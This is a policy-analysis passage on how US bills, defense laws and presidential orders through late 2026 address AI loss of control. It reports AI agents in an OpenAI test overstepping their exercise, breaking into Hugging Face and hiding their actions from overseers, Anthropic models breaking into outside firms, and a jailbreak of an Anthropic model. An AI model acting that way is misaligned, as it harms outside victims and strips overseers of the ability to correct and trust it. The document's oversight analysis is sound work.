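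Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, planned hearings on AI safety for the new Congress in response to covert tests of four popular chatbots by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. Within 12 hours of testing, each chatbot had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI replied that the agency had used an older version of ChatGPT. Hassan's hearings would therefore start with weaponization, although witnesses could raise loss of control.

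On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over concerns that more powerful chips might have reached Beijing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published the next day, mentions no follow-up to the "Rogue AI" hearing. It describes several bills and drafts in circulation, some bipartisan, but no consensus on which ideas could pass. Sanders had told the Senate that week that AI development should count as a national emergency and that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that experts say nobody can control. Stuart Russell, who had warned the Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, now compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

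Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which would give them the power to call hearings and choose most of the witnesses. Lawmakers had not yet decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Without one, the subject would keep going to whichever chairman took an interest, as it did when Hawley brought it to a subcommittee on disasters and the census.

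## What bills and defense laws say about loss of control

Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing ended without a recommendation, but by then members of both chambers had written several bills about dangerous AI. The bills name different dangers, and officials enforcing a bill could act only on the dangers it names. For example, a regulator authorized only to test whether a model helps people make bioweapons could not block a model for resisting shutdown. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. The closest it had come to a law on the subject was a provision in the defense act for 2026 that created a committee inside the Pentagon.

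### A bill about weapons alone

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a plan for overseeing frontier models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement published by Reed's office, listed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney described the danger as foreign adversaries and "bad actors" misusing AI.

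That December, the four and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire turned the plan into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Anyone who wanted to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to test it and send the office the results. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model and could have forbidden its release. A person who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

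The senators limited these powers to weaponization. One clause barred the office from requiring tests for risks "other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks". Another applied the same limit to standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The office would have measured danger by comparing what a person could do with the model to what they could do without it. This measure would have captured how much a model helped hackers, but not whether it hacked without being asked.

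The bill left room for loss of control in only one place, a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" that the office would have done every two years and reported to Congress. The office could not have blocked a model because of what it learned from the study.

The narrow list was defensible in 2024. The senators cited warnings about weapons from defense, intelligence and energy officials, and the Gladstone action plan had conceded there was no direct evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously. A short list also makes clear what a company has to prove. But a regulator who later saw evidence of a new danger would have needed another act of Congress to test for it. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks after its introduction.

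### Seven clauses from Hawley and Blumenthal

Hawley and Blumenthal put loss of control first among the "adverse AI incidents" in their testing bill of September 2025. Congress does not seem to have written a definition of loss of control into any enacted law, so theirs, which would bind developers if the bill passed, is the most useful to read closely. Any one of seven clauses in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is enough:

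- *(A) The system acts against its instructions or programming.* Nothing has to go badly wrong. A coding agent that edits a file after its user told it not to would qualify.
- *(B) It departs from rules that its designers or operators set.* These could include standing rules, such as a company's policy on acceptable use, as well as particular instructions.
- *(C) It alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization.* An agent that gave itself extra permissions would qualify even if it never used them.
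- *(D) It operates beyond the scope people intended.* This is probably the loosest clause, because developers sell general-purpose models without knowing everything that customers will do with them.
- *(E) It pursues goals other than the intended ones.* This comes closest to what researchers call misalignment. It is also the hardest to prove, since an investigator has to infer a system's goals from its behavior.
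- *(F) It subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.* Only this clause describes a system that people may be unable to correct or stop.
- *(G) It otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.* A break-in at one company would hardly count as harm to humanity, so this catch-all adds little.

OpenAI's agents probably met at least three of these clauses in July 2026. They broke the rules of their exercise (B), targeted a company outside it (D), and tried to hide their actions from their overseers (F).

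The phrase "designers or operators" is ambiguous when the two want different things. If a criminal runs a downloaded model and asks it for help with a poison, a model that helps breaks its designer's rules and meets clause (B), while one that refuses disobeys its operator and arguably meets clause (A). No sensible official would treat the refusal as loss of control. But the bill can naturally be read to treat the help as loss of control, and that reading would erase much of the line the senators drew elsewhere in the bill between weaponization and loss of control.

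The broad definition does limited harm in this bill because it has few legal consequences. The Energy Department would run a testing program and use the definition to collect data on how likely a model is to cause an incident. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release its model. Poor test results alone would not block a release.

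Any stronger measures would come later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill was still in the Commerce Committee in June 2026.

### Access for the National Security Agency

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) on July 21, the day OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it.

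The opening definitions in Warner's bill include a "safety incident", an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. They do not mention loss of control, but a system that escaped its operators' control could easily fit this description. Companies would report such incidents only if they chose to. After testing, the NSA would write guidance on threats to the models and on foreign actors using them for hacking, weapons or surveillance.

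The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that Warner's proposal would not require the government's approval before a release or compel a company to fix anything. The penalty clause is oddly drafted because it calls the NSA's security guidance "voluntary" but sets a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that a model is on sale without it.

A planned release would trigger Warner's requirement, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which were still being tested. His office presented the bill as part of an effort to strengthen national security, whose themes include technological competition with China (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

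### A power to order a shutdown

Two days after Warner, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Moran had already drafted an *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June, which would make some developers report incidents to the commerce secretary. In his office's announcement of the kill-switch bill, Lieu warned of powerful systems that "go rogue" or resist human intervention. Moran said that AI would keep advancing "and it should", so long as people kept the ability to control it.

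Large AI companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, including steps short of shutdown, such as slowing a model or returning to an earlier version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

If the secretary of homeland security determined that an incident had occurred, the department could order the company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records so investigators could study them. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

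Because a shutdown order is drastic, Lieu and Moran define loss of control more narrowly than the two senators did. Under their definition, a system has to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Their examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, altering safety restrictions, subverting a shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

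They also exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Researchers need this exclusion so they can provoke bad behavior without setting off an emergency. But it may also cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. The bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs, so the department could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

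The copy on Lieu's website has a July 13 drafting stamp, eight days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, so he and Moran probably did not have the case in mind when they wrote the exclusion. By August 6, Lieu was citing AI agents' hacks of other companies as the reason to pass the bill that year, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). If those hacks are the reason for the bill, the exclusion needs rewriting.

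The bill's reporting deadline and its emergency power also depend on somebody discovering the incident, which OpenAI was slow to do.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed House proposal. They began in June 2026 with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined model safety rules with workforce provisions, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo two outside audits a year.

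The draft would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labor groups criticized that part, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The draft's writers carried its safety provisions into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text dates from July 22.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, by "evading control" of its developer or user, causes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", which includes "loss of control of such model" with no minimum harm.

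*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes this difference. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads the reporting rule to mean that any model that breaks out of its test environment has escaped its developer's control, so the company would have to report it to the government within 72 hours. Regular reports of small escapes would help officials see how often they happen, which no one outside the companies now knows.

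That reading may be too hopeful, because Obernolte and Trahan do not define loss of control. A company's lawyers could use the much stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report* and conclude that a brief escape does not count. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition would make nearly every malfunction reportable. Regulators might define the term later, but defining it in the statute would be safer.

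Their clause on deception is more carefully written. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI designed its July test to measure hacking, so the exception probably would not cover the agents' efforts to hide their tracks. Even then, OpenAI would have to report them only if it found that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

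The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Marius Hobbhahn later recommended a similar arrangement, embedded evaluation, to senators. However, a developer that chooses its own verifier might look for a lenient one. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

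Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is manageable when a company can estimate both, but experts disagree widely about the probability of loss of control, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An initial order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes. Unlike Warner's bill, this power would cover models a company had never released. But an order would require a risk of disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the Hugging Face agents may not have met that standard. The power Lieu and Moran propose requires no particular amount of harm, but it starts only after an incident.

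Congress would have to reconcile the two bills to enact both. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A homeland security order based partly on fear of what a model might do next could conflict with that rule. The provision would also limit improvised action by a president, a concern since the Commerce Department used export controls in June to block access to Anthropic's new models.

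The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary says the clause targets laws such as California's Senate Bill 53, which already makes developers report loss of control. A national rule would cover companies everywhere, but if Congress left "loss of control" undefined, the rule could replace a working state requirement with a vaguer federal one.

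### What the defense laws require

Supporters of an AGI committee at the Pentagon first proposed it in a separate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), in July 2025. That December, House and Senate negotiators included a similar committee in the compromise text of the NDAA for 2026, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The act became law on December 18.

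*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA, required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, the other members are senior officers and officials, and the law reserves no seat for an outside researcher.

The committee's six duties include writing a policy for evaluating and adopting systems more advanced than any in existence, including ones that approach AGI, and for limiting their risks. It must also forecast where the technology is going and consider how it would affect military operations. Two of the duties concern what adversaries might do with advanced AI, including any attempt to build AGI.

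The remaining duty, a strategy for adopting and governing advanced AI, comes closest to addressing loss of control. As part of it, the committee's senior officials must assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical or other means. This assessment belongs to a study of AI's effects on commanders, however, and the section does not require the committee to say what the department would do if a commander could not stop a system.

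Congress also left AGI undefined in the law, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare notes, so committee members can decide how far ahead to look. The law requires meetings at least every three months, which means at least two by December 2026, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to announce them. The first public account of the committee's work may therefore be its report to Congress, which is due on January 31, 2027, and whose unclassified part the Pentagon has to publish. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

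Other provisions in the same act deal with more familiar problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team to set standards for AI models across the department, and a task force on "sandboxes", the isolated environments in which people experiment with AI. Good sandbox standards would help guard against loss of control, as the July break-in showed. Lawfare also reports that the NSA's AI Security Center must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other countries. Congress asked only for a study on keeping advanced AI under human control.

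In July 2026 the House passed its version of the next defense act by 216 votes to 212. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes two provisions relevant to human control. One would make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons to preserve commanders' responsibility for the use of force. It concerns what commanders may delegate, not loss of control. The other would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections. If the final law keeps the program, people could use it to report a system that defied its operators.

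A bill from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would go further with the Pentagon's suppliers, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 8, 2026). Companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to tell the department about past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions". They would also have to report thefts of model weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and worrying behavior within seven days of judging it serious.

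This is one of the clearest descriptions of loss of control in the proposals, even though Vincent's account does not use the term. The bill's title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, uses the language of counterintelligence, and Banks presented it as a defense against adversaries who want to steal American technology. Gillibrand talked about the Pentagon deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". Their cooperation suggests that a duty to report misbehaving AI can win the support of a Republican who cares mainly about China, at least when it comes with a duty to report spies.

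The bill would not require Anthropic to report if the company has no qualifying contract. The Pentagon's AI agreements of May 2026 included OpenAI but left out Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other companies.

### Which measures moved

The table compares the measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Date and main sponsors | Does it name loss of control? | Main requirement | Status |
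|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 2024; Romney, Reed, Moran (Kansas), King, Hassan | No, only weapons and cyber risks | Tests and federal review before release | Expired January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025; Hawley, Blumenthal | Yes, in seven clauses | Energy Department testing program | Not passed |
| NDAA for 2026, section 1535 | December 2025; House and Senate negotiators | No, but requires a study of human override | Pentagon committee and public report | Law |
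| Secure AI Development Act | July 2026; Warner | Not in its opening definitions | NSA access 21 days before release | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026; Lieu, Moran (Texas) | Yes, except during testing | Ability to shut down; federal orders | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026; Obernolte, Trahan | Yes, without a definition | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Not passed; Trahan rewriting it |
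| NDAA for 2027, House version | July 2026 | Covers AI incidents in general | Pentagon incident reporting | Passed the House; final text unsettled |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | October 2026; Banks, Gillibrand | Describes the behavior | Reports from large AI contractors | Not passed |
| Chip export bills | 2025 and 2026; several | No, they concern China's access to chips | Tighter limits on sales and remote use | Leaders of both parties want limits in the NDAA for 2027 |

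Chip controls had far more support in Congress than any of the safety bills. In November, lawmakers were trying to attach language from four chip bills to the final NDAA for 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One was the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from using them through data centers outside China. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported putting chip restrictions into the NDAA. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) had reported that lawmakers could not agree on a federal framework for AI, and no safety bill had won comparable support since then.

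A scandal involving Nvidia helped. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned after President Trump lobbied the board. In November, a House chairman released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.

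Members of Congress could have answered the Hugging Face break-in in the same way, since it also gave them a named company, an identifiable victim and plenty of publicity. One difference is that the government already licenses chip exports, so lawmakers only have to tighten an existing system. A safety law needs new offices, tests and definitions, and at least three House and Senate committees have a claim to jurisdiction over it.

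Another difference is that the China argument supports limits on chip sales but weighs against limits on AI developers. Republicans who backed the chip restrictions were willing to cost a leading American company business and to oppose a sales policy Trump had approved, so their reluctance to regulate AI laboratories can't come only from loyalty to him or a general dislike of burdening industry.

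The chip bills would do little to stop an American laboratory from losing control of its own system. Even if they gave the country room to adopt strict safety standards, as Amodei had hoped, Congress would still have to pass those standards.

### The new majorities and the veto

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire when this Congress ends, as the Romney bill did two years earlier. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and could fix the definitions then.

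Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. A united House majority could pass a safety bill without Republican help, but most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there.

A veto would be much harder to overcome. Trump has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, so he might well veto a binding law. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats would therefore need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

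Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would protect California's requirement. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. These changes would strengthen the bill on loss of control, but losing its Republican co-author would make it harder to find the votes to override state laws.

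Putting a measure in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) makes it harder to veto, because the president has to reject the whole defense bill to block it. Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Measures that concern the armed forces, such as the Banks-Gillibrand reporting rules, fit in the bill more easily than a general licensing or shutdown law would. The armed services committees would also have to give such a law space that their members want for other things.

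A new bipartisan group may help find Republican votes. In November, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-author of the kill-switch bill. More than two dozen members had joined by the end of the month. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, so its influence will depend on its members' standing with the committees.

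Some incoming committee chairs were already lobbying against a select panel on AI, which Jeffries, who was due to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out. The armed services committees can act before that dispute is settled. They are due to receive the Pentagon committee's report, which includes an assessment of whether people can override advanced AI, in the new Congress's first month.

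## Presidential orders, Pentagon policy and threat assessments

By December 2026 Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models, but a president can direct federal agencies without one. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an order that came closer to a binding rule on loss of control than anything Congress has enacted. Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, which a new president can do without Congress. Trump's directives of June 2026 again addressed the dangers of frontier models, but mainly as a cyber risk. They discussed control mostly as a quality the military should expect of the AI it buys.

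### A definition that included evading control

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

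The third example does not specify whether the evader is a model that deceives its supervisors or a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities. The order's next sentence mentions safeguards that keep users from exploiting unsafe capabilities, which suggests that its drafters were partly thinking of users. But the first reading fits the words better, since a criminal who hides from the police has not escaped human control.

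Biden told the commerce secretary to make the developers of such models report regularly to the government on their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidelines, the reports had to cover any tests a company had run on bioweapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Sam Altman had given senators much the same example of self-replication in May. A company that had not tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it under this interim rule.

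Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, as RAND's Jason Matheny had recommended to senators in April 2023. Biden justified this by saying the country needed a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI for its defense and critical infrastructure. The order brought AI's evasion of human control under a national-security law within months of the Senate hearing where Richard Blumenthal had discussed it separately from national security.

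Until the commerce secretary set better criteria, the reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold senators later used in their own bills. This was almost five times the outside estimate for GPT-4, so the most capable models of 2023 probably fell below it. The government also required reports of any very large computing cluster, including its location.

The companies had to report to the government but did not need its permission, so this part of the order gave officials no power to stop a developer that reported a model had copied itself. Biden asked for much more work on weaponization. The Energy Department had to build tools to evaluate nuclear, biological and chemical threats, the homeland security secretary had to report to him on the misuse of AI for such weapons, and the Pentagon had to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies.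 The order required no comparable study of models that evade control.

Even so, this was the furthest the warning got in Washington, judged by the fourth mark, a binding rule that names the danger. It met that mark before any congressional committee or advisory commission had recommended action on loss of control.

### The 2024 memorandum and the revocation

A year later Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Its opening section contains a version of the China argument, that unless the government adopts AI with "responsible speed" and ensures that American AI is safe, it risks "losing ground to strategic competitors". The same section warns that AI systems without sufficient protections could cause harm "even without malicious intent". Biden's staff presented safety and speed as parts of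 American leadership in AI, so they did not have to say which should take priority when the two conflict.

The practical work went to the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, which had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to measure whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The last two are similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2026 warning to senators about AI systems that do AI research and hide their misbehavior.

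The memorandum also required the institute to write guidance for developers on topics including weapons, automated hacking, harassment and malicious use. Models that act on their own were not on the list, so the government had to test for loss of control but did not yet have to advise companies about it.

The 180 days ran out on April 22, 2025. President Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers, and with it the only federal rule that had mentioned the evasion of human control. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could issue the same instruction.

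NSM-25 lasted longer, until Trump rescinded it in June 2026, so for more than sixteen months his administration was formally under a directive to test models for autonomous malicious behavior. It is unclear how much of it the agencies carried out. The testing depended on companies' cooperation, and Anthropic and OpenAI had separately agreed to give the Commerce Department access to major new models before and after release.

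Trump's orders started from American leadership in AI. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) opens by claiming that this leadership will promote security and "dominance across many domains". The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. The shift matters here because security measures protect AI systems from outsiders, while the warning about loss of control concerns harm the systems themselves may cause.

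### A voluntary review for cyber risk

On May 21, 2026, Trump rejected a draft executive order on frontier models hours before he was due to sign it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. On June 2 Trump privately signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

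The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. These become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that volunteers gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

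In a separate clause, the president ruled out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, which Altman had asked for three years earlier, in 2023.

Biden's order had named three dangers, and this process measures only one of them. A cyber benchmark would probably have flagged the models that broke into Hugging Face the following month, since they were evidently good at hacking, but it would not have measured whether they would attack a company that nobody had chosen as a target. Officials who know about a model's capabilities but not its tendency to misuse them might guard it well against thieves but supervise it poorly.

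The Congressional Research Service points to other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order left the agencies to define "covered frontier model" and provided no new money.

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, including by employing AI agents. This assumes a person is behind the agent. In the summer's break-ins, no person had picked the victims, so prosecutors would have had trouble proving the intent that hacking laws often require.

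Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, with governments able to block high-risk deployments, Lau and colleagues report. He listed four grounds for blocking a deployment: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and autonomous self-improvement. In July 2023 he had mentioned autonomous models to senators only as a long-term risk.

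### Two models withdrawn in June

About two weeks after the order, the administration showed that it could use compulsion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's guardrails, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. He refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify cutting off access so broadly.

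The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not selectively block foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it removed public access everywhere. On June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company failed to meet its commitments.

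Officials had first told reporters that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could bypass the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Security experts said that might be impossible. A bipartisan group of House members asked what legal basis the controls had, and a legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued. Near the end of the month, the White House also persuaded OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a few vetted organizations, without a formal order.

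The whole episode concerned weaponization, the fear that users, especially foreign ones, would get a model to do something its maker had forbidden. Export controls suit that fear because they govern who may have a product. They work poorly against loss of control, since a company could keep running the model internally with American staff. At least one of Anthropic's models had already broken into an outside company's computers by June. Anthropic did not discover this until July, and neither the company nor the government knew about it during the two weeks they argued over a jailbreak.

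The affair also showed that the executive branch can quickly stop a frontier model without a new law. The Gladstone action plan had proposed emergency powers that would work about as fast, but under a statute and with compensation for companies that officials wrongly stopped.

In July the administration returned to cooperation. It opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, to help fix software flaws that AI models discover. It also sent the leading laboratories a draft of the voluntary standards, which it had not published by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues. Bloomberg reported that officials were considering an independent watchdog modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had replaced the AI Safety Institute, left after three months. The safety accord that AI executives signed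 at the White House in late September was also voluntary and does not meet the fourth mark.

### NSPM-11 and the meaning of control

On June 5, three days after the order on frontier models, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. It covers the AI that the military, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption, and much of the memorandum supports that. Agencies must remove barriers to rapid deployment, give staff the newest models without delay, and secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary.

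Yet NSPM-11 contains the clearest official language on control of any of these documents. It requires agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each term. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

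Loss of control is almost exactly a failure of both steerability and controllability. A system that nobody could steer might act against its operators' intentions, and if it were also uncontrollable, they could not correct it. The memorandum never uses the phrase "loss of control", but an official who applied its definitions would have to guard against it. Agencies must also prioritize research on both qualities.

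The instruction covers only systems that security agencies adopt, so it would not apply to a model that a company was testing for itself. Nobody outside the government can enforce it in court. Its definition of incident response covers degraded performance, lost or leaked data, malfunctions and hostile attacks. OpenAI's agents in July did their work too well, on the wrong target, so an agency that followed the definition literally might not have treated that as an incident.

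The memorandum gives at least as much attention to the risk of control by the wrong people. In the same paragraph, Trump requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers for up to a year. Many readers thought this was aimed at Anthropic, whose terms of service had prohibited uses the Pentagon wanted. The NSA reportedly kept access to an Anthropic model under a waiver.

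Commanders have good reason to fear a supplier that can switch off their software during a war, but that ability is also a safeguard. In July, the developer, OpenAI, stopped the agents and quarantined the model. If the developer of a military system can't intervene, the forces that run it have to notice and fix problems themselves, with less knowledge of how the model works. The kill-switch bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced seven weeks later would require large AI companies to be able to shut models down, an ability that NSPM-11 is meant to deny them in military systems. Congress and the Pentagon would need to settle who should be able to shut down military models.

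### How closely the Pentagon watches its own AI

The Pentagon set its direction before NSPM-11, declaring in a January 2026 memo that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review published on October 14. The department's six tenets for responsible AI are in a 2021 memo that encourages real-time monitoring of systems in use. GAO asked officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way how they were applying the tenets.

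- Six of the ten had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment.
- Four answered that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Monitoring is half of NSPM-11's definition of controllability, so the last answer is the most troubling. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were so early that an official might reasonably not know yet. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But the office that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

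A different part of the department has written stricter rules for a narrower problem. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 8, Pentagon software teams have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, have a person review and approve any AI-made change to functions critical to security or safety, and record which models they used. The rules don't mention loss of control and may be meant only to catch bugs. They would still do more than most of the broader documents, because they would make it harder for a coding agent to weaken a safeguard without anyone noticing.

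### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment over force

Debates about military AI more often center on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets on its own.

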